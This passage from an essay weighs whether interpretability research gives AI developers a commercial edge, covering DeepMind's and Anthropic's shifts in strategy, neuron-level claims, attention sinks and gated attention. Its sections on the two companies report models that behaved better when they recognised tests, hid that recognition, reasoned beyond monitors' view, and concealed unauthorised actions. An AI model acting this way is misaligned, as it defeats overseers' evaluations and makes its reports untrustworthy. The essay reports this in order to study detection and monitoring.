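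That last remark also supports the other side, because it implies that a developer who found a short explanation of some large part of a model could replace that part with something that needs much less compute, which would be very valuable. The compression argument is also strongest against explaining a whole model at once. Finding the Texas step between Dallas and Austin in Claude 3.5 Haiku didn't require compressing the whole model. A developer looking for one fault might need only a local explanation of that size, if it can find one reliably.

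The list of failures is harder to answer, although Hendrycks and Hiscott chose it to make a case and judge most of the methods as science or safety tools, not as sources of income. They still recommend representation engineering, a way of studying internals that uses patterns of activity across many neurons to detect and change traits such as honesty. Hendrycks helped develop this approach, so he has a stake in the comparison. If it works, developers may benefit from looking inside their models without working out the mechanisms.

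Sayash Kapoor argues that developers can make models behave safely by other means, such as filters that check a model's answer before the user sees it, an example he gave VentureBeat. A filter can block a dangerous answer whether or not anyone knows why the model produced it, and developers who do know why still need a way to block it. Kapoor also stresses that a model's power depends on the tools and interfaces people connect it to, which they can restrict from outside. He warns against a "fallacy of inscrutability", the belief that nobody can responsibly use or regulate a system without understanding its insides. People judge most technologies by whether they work reliably in real conditions.

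Kapoor was talking about safety, but a bank choosing between two models could reason the same way. It wants fewer bad answers, and it will buy a filter if that removes them for less money. Very rare errors could still get through, because a filter can miss a case its designers never imagined, and testing the filter has the same limits as testing the model. Interpretability would have to catch enough of those cases to justify its price.

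### Why the record may not last

One reply is that the field is young, which is a reason to keep some money in it but not to expect a profit. Interpretability work on image recognition goes back more than a decade, but Anthropic only published its sparse autoencoders for a production language model in 2024. Potts (2025) wrote in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that innovation had been incredibly fast and that success stories were multiplying, even though people in the field were used to reactions ranging from scepticism to dismissal. Neural networks disappointed investors and researchers for decades before they took over AI, but plenty of other young methods disappointed people and then disappeared.

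A better reply is that trial and error may not always be the cheapest way to improve a model. Studying a model's internals first is most useful when experiments are expensive and blind guesses rarely work. Past success shows only that experiments were cheap enough, or guesses good enough, and both could change. Patel and Han point out that most of the text collections they tested are selections from the same web crawl, and that filtering a finite stock can bring only limited gains. As the easy improvements run out, fewer guesses should succeed.

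Experiments could also become more expensive. If the most valuable changes show their benefits only at large scale, developers will have to run larger experiments to find them. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some of these changes may even look harmful in a small model. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, expects this to slow automated research only slightly, because he guesses that AI companies measure their progress every few months, as their training runs grow. If experiments were more expensive, a good way to predict their results would be more valuable, but interpretability would still have to provide one, and a mechanism that researchers find in a small model might look quite different in a large one.

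### When AI runs the experiments

AI systems now do much of the work of improving AI, which could make understanding model internals either more or less of a competitive advantage. METR's assessment found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. The speed-up could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks.

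One argument that developers can win without understanding model internals is that AI agents can test ideas by trial and error on a large scale. A human team may have time to try only twenty ideas in a month, so it has to choose them carefully. A thousand agents can write and run the code for every idea anyone has. Patel and Han report AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's remark that many past improvements in training data look like things automated researchers could simply test. Agents also do best when they have a clear score to improve, such as training loss. There is no agreed measure of whether an explanation of a model is correct, so an agent could produce a hundred plausible circuits in an afternoon and leave people to work out which are real.

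Automated search doesn't always find a better design, though. The 2021 comparison of transformer changes included the Evolved Transformer, which was found by software that tried many alternatives. Its final loss was 1.890, slightly worse than the ordinary transformer's 1.865, although it used about an eighth fewer operations.

The opposite argument starts from the fact that agents still need computers on which to run their experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula of Greenblatt's in which progress depends on research labour L, by people or AI, and on computation for experiments E:

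progress ∝ L^0.55 × E^0.45

If AI multiplies labour by ten and computation stays the same, progress rises by a factor of 10^0.55, or about 3.5. Tadepalli argues that a company with more productive researchers would also buy more computation, and that allowing for this reduces AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration to less than half.

Under this formula, ideas become plentiful and the computation to test them becomes scarce. That should increase the value of anything that helps a developer choose the right experiment. It should also make inspection cheaper relative to experiments, because inspection has mostly required skilled labour, such as the months people spent on Chinchilla. Agents could trace circuits, label features and check the labels around the clock, and the developer would benefit even if no person read the results.

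This second argument depends on agents using what they find inside a model to predict which changes will work. If they instead learn to guess better from the results of thousands of earlier experiments, more of their guesses will succeed without any inspection, so interpretability would add less. Developers with the most computation would be best placed to do this, since they have the most past experiments to learn from.

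## The case that partial tools are enough

Some researchers think that nobody may ever completely reverse-engineer a frontier model, but that developers can still benefit from tools that read or change one internal property, such as probes and steering. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had adopted this view over the previous year, and Anthropic's interpretability team moved much closer to it during 2026.

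### Google DeepMind's change of course

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* takes its main example from a competitor. When Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misbehaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action when it noticed one. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic used steering to weaken this awareness. The usual recipe is to run two prompts that differ mainly in the property of interest, here whether the situation looks like a test, and subtract one set of activations from the other:

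v = a(test) − a(real)

While the model works on a task, the researchers then replace its activations a with

a′ = a − s·v

where s sets the strength of the change. With the awareness turned down, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved about 8% of the time.

The best vector came from a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not beat it despite years of work on them. The researchers had a very incomplete picture of what else was happening inside Sonnet. In a 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, a leader of the DeepMind work, used the same case to argue for testing research on concrete tasks. The 8% figure warrants some caution, because altering activations can have side effects and it is hard to verify that a model misbehaves because it no longer suspects a test.

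The DeepMind team, disappointed by its own and others' progress, gave up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. It listed several obstacles besides superposition. Models now write long chains of reasoning and call outside tools, so the process that leads to an answer is much more complicated than a single pass through the network. Sparse autoencoders copy activations with errors that show no sign of going away. When a researcher switches off one component of a model, others can compensate, which hides what the first one did. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, reports that Nanda thinks the most ambitious vision of the field is "probably dead". In its post, the team takes a milder view, calling full reverse-engineering one bet among several and accepting that more time and investment might make it work.

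The team now starts from a problem that matters for the safe arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across intellectual work). It asks whether its experience with model internals gives it an advantage, since better training data or ordinary fine-tuning is often enough. Then it picks a "proxy task", a measurable version of the problem that it can study on today's models. If the goal is to stop future models from behaving differently when tested, the proxy task is to suppress that behaviour in a current model. Researchers can still follow their curiosity, but after about two weeks they aim to look for a task that can validate what they found.

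On each task, the DeepMind team tries prompting, reading the model's written reasoning, probing and steering before anything more complicated. It learned this from its work on sparse autoencoders in 2024, when it judged progress by how accurately they copied activations for a given number of active features. The scores improved, but nobody could say how much error was acceptable. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that putting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a language model made it predict text only as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Papers often reported the damage on a scale that made it look small. The team says it learned far more once it compared autoencoders with simpler methods on real tasks, where the autoencoders often did worse. It still recommends them for discovering things in a model that nobody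 thought to look for.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that this approach makes researchers do the extra work of interpretability and then judges them against black-box methods that don't require it. Work then survives if it improves a score, whether or not anyone understands the model better. This is a fair concern about interpretability as a science. But a developer deciding how to spend its budget has to make this comparison, so DeepMind's standard is the right one for a commercial claim.

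### Anthropic's change of course

Anthropic's team used to have a more ambitious aim than the near-term safety work it now favours. Lindsey describes that aim as fully understanding neural networks by breaking them into interpretable components and explaining how these interact. His update of 3 December 2026 gives several reasons for the change.

Black-box monitoring may be getting worse. Developers can catch some misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning, but this fails if the model does more of its thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If the trend continues, tools that read activations will become more valuable relative to the alternatives, even if the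 tools don't improve.

Lindsey also wants to explain specific incidents. AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Anthropic needs to work out what the model was "thinking" at the time and explain it to the public. Another aim is to anticipate how training will affect a model's alignment. The team still does basic science on how models think and generalise, but it no longer insists on breaking everything down into its smallest parts.

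A tool that Anthropic published in May 2026 fits the new direction well. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. One describes an activation in ordinary words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from those words alone. Reinforcement learning rewards accurate rebuilding, so the description has to carry information about the activation. The training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable, but they became more informative as it went on.

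Anthropic used this tool while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers confirmed these findings with other methods, which is necessary because the tool can invent thoughts the model never had, and a reader can't trace which part of an activation led to which words. An auditor looking for leads can tolerate these faults more easily than a bank that wants a reliable reason for refusing a loan.

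### What this means for a bet on full understanding

In 2025, Amodei guessed that a full "MRI for AI" would take five to ten years. Anthropic's interpretability team has since shifted towards work meant to produce results much sooner. Neither Anthropic's team nor Google DeepMind's says it changed course to make money. Both want to reduce risks from AI soon, and Google DeepMind puts special weight on the possibility that AGI will arrive within two to five years. Someone who expects to have little time will choose quick projects even if a slow one would eventually be worth more. So these decisions are weak evidence about how much full understanding would be worth, but much better evidence about when it might arrive, because few people are better placed to judge the timing.

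If a company discounts future income by 20% a year, a payoff ten years away is worth only about a sixth as much today (1/1.2¹⁰ ≈ 0.16), before allowing for the chance that it never comes. Partial tools could earn income in the meantime and might also pay for some of the deeper research.

Even so, at least one frontier developer seems interested in the deeper research. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI and Goodfire discussed a possible acquisition or partnership, and OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata. Cammarata, who used to study neurons at OpenAI and is now at Goodfire, thinks full understanding may be much closer than the field believes.

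### The neuron for cars and cats

InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, contains a neuron that responds both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. It became a famous example of a neuron that responds to unrelated things, which researchers explained by superposition. If they are right, the pairing of cats and cars is close to arbitrary, and researchers must use a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate such responses before they can study them.

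In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread such examples. He now thinks the neuron detects one thing, a V shape shared by cat faces and car fronts, and that people missed this because they described the neuron by the objects in the pictures. A researcher who knows this can study the neuron directly and examine how later neurons use the V.

Cammarata thinks most of the remaining strange mixtures come from a process he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts by detecting a narrow pattern and spreads to related ones. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the final result might conclude that the network had combined unrelated things.

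He blames much of the confusion about InceptionV1 on faults in its design. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were when he used newer architectural improvements with the same model size and training data. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had neurons for broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for particular cars.

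In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons in a language model interpretable, by its most generous measure. In Qwen3-32B, a recent language model with public weights, he estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activity, counted separately) have one main function. About 7% more have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He calls these audits preliminary and warns that the percentages depend on how much weak activity is included and what counts as a single function.

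Cammarata also co-authored a follow-up technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The researchers find that few neurons matter at once and that short descriptions can predict when neurons fire. They ran one test on a Qwen model that sends each token to a few specialised sub-networks. When they kept only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen sub-networks, the loss rose by 2.9%.

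Bushnaq's warning about scales applies here too, because a 2.9% higher loss can matter more than it seems to. Under the simple scaling law L ≈ a·C^(−α), with α set at 0.05 for illustration, a developer would get that higher loss by using a little over half the training computation (1.029^(−1/0.05) ≈ 0.56). The discarded neurons may therefore contribute a good deal to the model's performance.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, ran a similar test on 23 open models and asked how many neurons each needed to stay within the same 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share. In Google's Gemma 3 family, it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 model still needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest, so anyone trying to follow its reasoning has far more to read.

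### How much of a model people understand today

Experts' reactions to Cammarata's essay ranged from delight to irritation. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, reports three objections. Christopher Potts of Stanford, who had defended interpretability against its sceptics a year earlier, said the essay was little more than a hunch and didn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that under 0.01% of a leading model's workings are understood by anyone, and thought the essay would mislead the public about the state of the field. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture much.

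Cammarata finds 90% of neurons legible, while Hilton thinks people understand less than 0.01% of a model. They are probably measuring different things. Cammarata counts neurons whose function he can name, while Hilton is talking about the workings of the whole model. Naming each neuron's function wouldn't explain how the neurons work together, just as a list of employees' job titles wouldn't explain how a company reached a decision. A model with a million neurons has about half a trillion pairs of neurons, and although most pairs won't matter, someone has to find those that do. Cammarata accepts that nobody yet knows how much combinations of neurons matter, and says that some readers have taken his claims too far.

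Researchers have no agreed unit for measuring understanding, so neither percentage can settle the argument. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) proposes judging an explanation by whether it predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does, which is a more useful standard. The result could depend heavily on which texts researchers choose. Neurons that seem easy to explain on ordinary documents might be much harder to explain on jailbreaks, nonsense or patterns the model has to learn from the prompt. Success on open models also doesn't guarantee success on closed models whose architecture is secret.

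Neurons can be useful even if Cammarata is wrong about the rest. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons from open models and used them as tools without further training or labelled examples. The neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. They usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers, but they did better than a keyword search. Knowing roughly what some neurons do therefore had practical benefits, even without an explanation of any whole model.

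### Steady or all-or-nothing

The disagreement is now about whether the benefit grows steadily with understanding, so that each mechanism a developer learns about is worth something, or stays close to zero until the developer understands nearly everything.

Both patterns can hold for the same model, depending on what the developer is trying to sell. Suppose a model has 50 mechanisms that could each cause a serious failure, and researchers understand each one with probability u, independently of the others. The chance that they understand all 50 is u⁵⁰. If u is 90%, they will understand 45 on average, which is a great help to an engineer fixing faults, but the chance that they understand all 50 is only 0.5%. Even if u is 99%, that chance is about 61%, and in practice the researchers wouldn't know that there were 50 to find.

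Lower running and repair costs fit the steady pattern best. A probe that catches one kind of misuse, or an investigation that finds the cause of one fault, can save money even if developers don't understand the rest of the model. Permission to sell sooner also fits, if whoever decides on the release accepts evidence short of proof. Anthropic's audits already use such evidence. In the Sonnet 4.5 case, however, the tool revealed misbehaviour that the ordinary tests had missed, and such a finding is more likely to delay a release than to speed it up.

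Partial tools are not enough for a customer who will pay more only for a firm limit on errors, because one unexplained mechanism can break that promise. Nor are they enough for a regulator that demands an accurate reason for every decision. Customers who demand less might pay for partial tools, but they would be buying better monitoring or fewer faults, so the developer would have to beat black-box methods that offer the same thing.

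Either partial or nearly complete understanding of a model's internals could lead to a better model. Goodfire's plan to filter what a model learns, one feature at a time, would bring gradual benefits. Writing a language model by hand, or replacing a large one with a much smaller program that does the same job, would require nearly complete understanding.

In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one critic argues that people can rarely foresee the uses of the most important breakthroughs. Newton and Darwin, the critic says, could not have planned their work around its later uses, especially with a ten-year limit. Another commenter replies that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. Both may be right about the history of science, but companies are less able than universities to wait for a major breakthrough.

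So far, only partial tools have been useful inside frontier developers, so a developer hoping for an edge in the next few years has to get it from those tools. Full understanding could still bring a large benefit, since a benefit that depends on complete understanding wouldn't appear any earlier. Some of the best partial tools are very simple, and a rival can make a steering vector from two prompts in an afternoon.

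## Whether it makes models more capable

A more capable model is the most valuable thing a developer could get from interpretability, but it is hard to know when interpretability caused the improvement. Researchers often look inside a model after it has improved and then explain why. That may be good science, but it gives no competitive edge because the developer already has the better model. Showing a commercial benefit requires examples in which researchers inspected a model first and what they learned led to the improvement. A few published improvements come close, and the best documented ones began with studies of attention.

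### Induction heads and the H3 layer

Each attention layer contains many heads, which work in parallel and move different information between positions in the text. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studies induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. If a text contains token A followed by token B, and A then appears again, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict B next. A head in an earlier layer copies into each position a record of the token before it. The induction head uses these records to find the position after the earlier A, which holds B, and copies B forward. This works for any A and B, even random tokens, so the model need not have seen the pair in training.

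Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it reads more of a text. They measured it by comparing the loss on the 500th token with the loss on the 50th. Across 34 transformers, induction heads formed during the same short stage of training in which most in-context learning appeared. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning, but the evidence for large models was only correlational. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) later removed induction heads from somewhat larger models working on an artificial task. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights fell to chance, and one with 3 billion did much worse. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference.

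In 2023, Hobbhahn and Chan knew of two papers on improving models that had taken their motivation from this research. Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, fit that description. They wanted to replace attention, which compares every token with every other, so that its cost grows with the square of the text's length. State space models avoid this by carrying a running summary of fixed size:

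xᵢ = A xᵢ₋₁ + B uᵢ

yᵢ = C xᵢ + D uᵢ

Here uᵢ is the input at position i, xᵢ is the summary, yᵢ is the output, and training determines the matrices A, B, C and D. Such models were good at audio but worse than transformers at language.

To find out why, Fu and colleagues gave small networks two artificial tasks based on what induction heads do. In one, the network has to recall which token followed a special marker earlier in the sequence. In the other, called associative recall, it reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" and has to answer "2" when it sees "a" again. The older state space layers, S4D and Gated State Spaces, failed at least one task badly. Fu and colleagues concluded that these layers could not reliably remember what came after a particular event, or compare tokens that were far apart. They designed a new layer, H3, to do both:

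output = Q ⊙ SSM_diag(SSM_shift(K) ⊙ V)

Q, K and V are the input multiplied by three different matrices. SSM_shift is a state space model that stores the last few tokens in order, so multiplying its output by V can record that "2" came straight after "a". SSM_diag stores the "2" for the rest of the text, and multiplying by Q retrieves it when "a" appears again.

The table shows how two-layer networks did on the tasks and how 12-layer language models with about 125 million weights did on ordinary web text. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.

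| Layer | Induction task | Associative recall | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4D | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Attention | 100% | 100% | 20.6 |

In this case, knowledge about internals clearly came before the design, but that knowledge was fairly modest. Fu and colleagues needed to know what induction heads do, but not how any particular model's weights do it, and they took associative recall from a 2016 paper unrelated to induction heads.

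H3 alone was still slightly worse than a transformer. A hybrid that kept two attention layers and used H3 for the rest had a perplexity of 19.6, better than the transformer's 20.6. Replacing H3 in the hybrid with Gated State Spaces, the layer that had done worst on both tasks, gave a perplexity of 19.8. So most of the hybrid's advantage came from mixing two types of layer, and only 0.2 points from the layer designed around induction heads. Fu and colleagues trained hybrids with up to 2.7 billion weights. The largest had a perplexity of 5.4 on a standard collection of texts, against 5.7 for GPT-Neo, a transformer of the same size. A smaller hybrid generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a comparable transformer.

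Hybrids have lasted better than H3 itself. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025) credits H3 with closing most of the gap between state space layers and attention, and traces some of the fast software for later models to it. According to *dQwen3.5* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models use three layers of a newer recurrent type, Gated DeltaNet, for every attention layer. Alibaba kept that ratio for a later design. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) reports that the hybrid beat a full-attention version on eight of nine selected benchmarks, but cautions that this doesn't show which component was responsible.

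Gated DeltaNet passes its inputs through short convolutions, which combine each token with the few before it. This resembles H3's shift layer but may not derive from it. *What Broke & Why* (2026) says that Qwen3.5's developers settled on three recurrent layers per attention layer by testing alternatives, and that a model with seven loses recall. Fu and colleagues' tasks measured recall, so they had identified a real weakness that still limits such designs. But a developer can measure recall without looking inside the model. Some developers avoid recurrent layers altogether, as in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), which uses sliding windows and a compressed form of attention.

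### Why attention has to go somewhere

Another finding about attention has had a more direct influence on commercial models. To decide how much a head at token i should draw on an earlier token j, the model computes a score aᵢⱼ, which is high when the two match. It then turns the scores into weights with a formula called softmax:

sᵢⱼ = exp(aᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(aᵢₖ)

The sum covers every token the head can attend to, so the weights always add up to 1. Even when none of those tokens is relevant, the head must distribute all of its weight among them. This happens in an induction head whenever the current token has not appeared earlier in the text. Models learn to put the excess weight on the first few tokens, which every later token can attend to. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) named these tokens attention sinks.

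Xiao and colleagues were investigating why a model fails when it stores information about only the most recent tokens. Models store this information, called keys and values, to avoid computing it again, and storing less of it saves memory. When the researchers kept it for only the last 1,024 tokens of a book, the perplexity of Llama-2-13B rose to 5,158, which made the model useless. Keeping it for the first four tokens and the last 1,020 brought perplexity down to 5.40. Replacing the first four tokens with line breaks gave a similar result, 5.60, so the position of these tokens mattered much more than their meaning. Attention maps of a smaller Llama model showed heavy weight on the first token in every layer above the bottom two.

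The resulting method, StreamingLLM, keeps four sink tokens and a sliding window of recent ones. It ran stably on texts of 4 million tokens and was up to 22.2 times as fast per token as recomputing the window each time, the only alternative of acceptable quality. Xiao and colleagues report that NVIDIA, Intel and Hugging Face have added it to their software for running models. Researchers still use it, for example in *Sliding-window beats linear attention* (2026), which keeps the four sink tokens. In this case, understanding the model led to a simple change that people adopted. The change reduced the computation needed to run models on long streams of text, but it did not make them more capable, since they still cannot use anything that has dropped out of the window.

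Xiao and colleagues also proposed building a sink into new models by starting every training text with a special token. They tried this on a model with 160 million weights, and its benchmark scores hardly changed. OpenAI put the sink into the formula instead, in gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights it published in August 2025:

sᵢⱼ = exp(aᵢⱼ) / (exp(b) + Σₖ exp(aᵢₖ))

Each head learns its own number b. Suppose a head receives 100 irrelevant tokens, all with a score of 0. Under the ordinary formula, each gets 1% of the weight, so the head outputs an average of irrelevant information. If b is 7, exp(b) is about 1,097, so the 100 tokens together get only about 8% of the weight and the sink gets the rest. As *Heads of Security* (2026) explains, the model discards the sink's share without scaling up the others, so the head can contribute almost nothing.

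OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the term as similar to attention sinks and to "off-by-one attention", a 2023 proposal to add 1 to the denominator. It says the term is meant to let a head ignore every token. This is good evidence that research on internals informed the design, but the card's description of the architecture doesn't include a test of how much the change helped.

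Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 309 billion weights in which most attention layers see only the last 128 tokens. This cuts the memory and computation that attention needs on long texts almost sixfold, but such short windows usually reduce quality. Xiaomi tested whether a learned sink could prevent this, using models with 32 billion weights. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the model with full attention scored 57.3, the one with short windows scored 54.9, and the one with short windows and a learned sink scored 58.3. The pattern was similar on a set of difficult reasoning tasks (54.7, 52.4 and 56.1). The sink made no difference on school maths problems.

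This is the best evidence among the cases here that a finding about internals improved a large commercial model. The people who used the finding did not need a complete theory of sinks, which Xiaomi says is still an active area of research. Trial and error also contributed. Surprisingly, 512-token windows did much worse than 128-token windows on some long-text tests. After seeing this result, Xiaomi offered the hypothesis that short windows may force a cleaner division of labour between layers.

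Other developers have had less success with learned sinks. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that a sink like the one in gpt-oss brought no clear or consistent improvement, so MiniMax left it out. In several heads, the first token still acted as a sink anyway. The model in *InfiX-V1* (2026) has learned sinks, but short windows still reduced its quality until its developers gave the windowed layers more key-value heads. This may be because a learned sink helps most when a short window hides the first token, leaving the model with no natural sink.

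Researchers were still working out the mechanism in 2026. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) found that removing a single learned term from the attention scores greatly weakened the sink in GPT-2, a small model from 2019. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) suggests that the first token in gpt-oss may also supply a constant signal that the learned sink cannot provide. If so, developers have replaced only part of what the first token does.

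### A gate that came before its explanation

Alibaba's Qwen team found another way to let a head do nothing, mainly by trying many options. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, compared more than 30 variants of attention with added gates. The best one multiplies each head's output by numbers between 0 and 1:

Y′ = Y ⊙ σ(XW)

Y is the head's output, X is the model's input at the current token, W is a matrix of learned weights, and σ maps each result to a value between 0 and 1. A gate close to 0 blocks the head's output.

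In a model with 15 billion weights, about 2.5 billion of them active for each token, the gate lowered perplexity from 6.026 to 5.761 and raised the MMLU score from 58.79 to 60.82. It slowed the model by less than 2%. The model's larger size doesn't fully explain the improvement, because the gate added only about 200 million weights, and adding 400 million to other parts of the model lowered perplexity only to 5.964. The share of attention going to the first token also fell, from 46.7% to 4.8%.

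The team's other variants suggest that the gate's removal of the attention sink explains at most part of the model's improvement.

| Gate on the attention output | Perplexity | Attention on the first token |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.026 | 46.7% |
| Cannot close below one half | 5.900 | 45.1% |
| Shared by all heads | 5.801 | 30.1% |
| Separate for each head | 5.761 | 4.8% |

A gate that could close only halfway produced nearly half of the improvement while leaving the attention sink almost intact. A gate shared by all heads produced about 85% of the improvement, with 30% of attention still going to the first token.

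Qiu and colleagues give two reasons for the gains. First, ordinary attention applies two matrix multiplications in a row, which can't compute anything a single multiplication couldn't. A gate between them lets the layer compute more kinds of function. Second, the best gates are close to 0 most of the time, so they filter out information irrelevant to the current token. The team developed this explanation after finding which gates performed well, then checked it with further variants. It also accounts for some failures, such as a gate placed after both multiplications, which barely helped.

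*Quantizable Transformers*, a 2023 paper that Qiu and colleagues name as the closest to their own, had already reached a similar design by starting from the internals. It used gates to remove extreme activations, which make it difficult to store a model in fewer bits. So inspection could have led a developer to gated attention two years earlier. But that paper mainly aimed to make models easier to compress, and only the Qwen team's broad search showed how much gates could improve a large language model.

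The size of the gain depends on the model. Under the simple scaling law L ≈ a·C^(−α), with α again set at 0.05 for illustration, the 15-billion-weight model improved by as much as it would have with about 1.7 times the training computation. Qiu and colleagues also trained a model with 1.7 billion weights on 3.5 trillion tokens, narrowing another part of it to make room for the gate. The gate lowered that model's perplexity only from 6.180 to 6.130, about what 9% more computation would achieve. Gates also allowed a higher learning rate, at which the ordinary model failed to train. When the team extended the 1.7-billion-weight model to read 128,000 tokens, it scored 58.82 on a long-text benchmark with gates and 31.65 without. They think the ordinary model's sinks adapt poorly to longer texts, but have no rigorous explanation.

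A paper on gated attention won a best paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. According to the award announcement, Alibaba uses the gate in its Qwen3-Next models. Alibaba Cloud quotes the selection committee as expecting the idea to be "widely adopted". But it may not help every design. In *InfiX-V1*, gated attention with more query heads did no better than adding key-value heads.

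Nobody in these examples compared a full-sized frontier model with an otherwise identical one that lacked the change. The largest models compared had 2.7 billion weights in Fu and colleagues' work, 15 billion in the Qwen team's, and 32 billion in Xiaomi's. Developers then used sinks and gates in larger models, so they evidently trusted the results to carry over. They normally adopt new designs this way, and it would be unfair to hold interpretability to a higher standard, but the benefit at frontier scale remains uncertain. Leading closed models may contain similar or better parts, but their developers don't publish the designs.

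### How the tools compare with simpler methods

Researchers could see attention sinks in ordinary maps of attention weights. They have put far more effort into sparse autoencoders, which have been less useful for changing or monitoring models. *AxBench* (2025) compared ways of making a model follow an instruction while bringing a chosen concept into its answer, including turning up a feature from a sparse autoencoder, writing the request into the prompt, and fine-tuning the model. Prompting and fine-tuning both worked better than sparse autoencoders, so a developer who can get the behaviour with a prompt has little reason to search for a feature.

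Later work weakens this conclusion slightly. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that *AxBench* underestimated sparse autoencoders. They used labelled examples to choose better features and describe them more accurately. Steering with those features came close to the benchmark's results for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of extra weights. This suggests that part of the earlier problem was finding the right feature, rather than steering with it. But the method still did not outperform LoRA, and it needs labelled examples, while one of the main advantages of sparse autoencoders is that they find features without any.

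The results for detection were also disappointing. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes on the features of sparse autoencoders and compared them with simpler classifiers. They chose difficult settings where they expected the autoencoders' ready-made concepts to help. The features did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods brought no consistent improvement, even on tasks that had seemed promising, such as spotting poor-quality data. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers describe being "initially tricked by promising results" that disappeared once they looked hard for a strong alternative. Their negative result is more convincing because they had wanted sparse autoencoders to succeed.

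Google DeepMind's negative result from 2025 counts against only one way of analysing a model's internals. In the test of detecting harmful intent, which included types of message that had not appeared in training, the simple baseline that won was a linear probe, which also reads the model's activations. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues called such probes "really good and cheap". Prompting and fine-tuning, the rival methods in *AxBench*, don't require a developer to inspect activations. Together, these studies suggest that internals are more useful for detecting something in a model than for controlling its behaviour.

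*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) strengthens the case against current sparse autoencoders. It tested four leading designs on artificial data whose true features were known in advance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of those features, even though they reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. An autoencoder can therefore reproduce activations fairly well while misidentifying most of the features behind them. The method may work better on real models, but nobody has a list of their true features to check against.

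### Training a model with its own signals

Goodfire has turned probes into a training method. McGrath's pirate example was a toy, but *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) tackles hallucination, a problem that developers badly want to solve. The paper uses Gemma-3-12B, a model whose weights, about 12 billion of them, Google has published. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, works well for maths and code because software can check the answers cheaply. Checking the facts in a long answer usually requires a second, more capable model with web search, which is slow and expensive.

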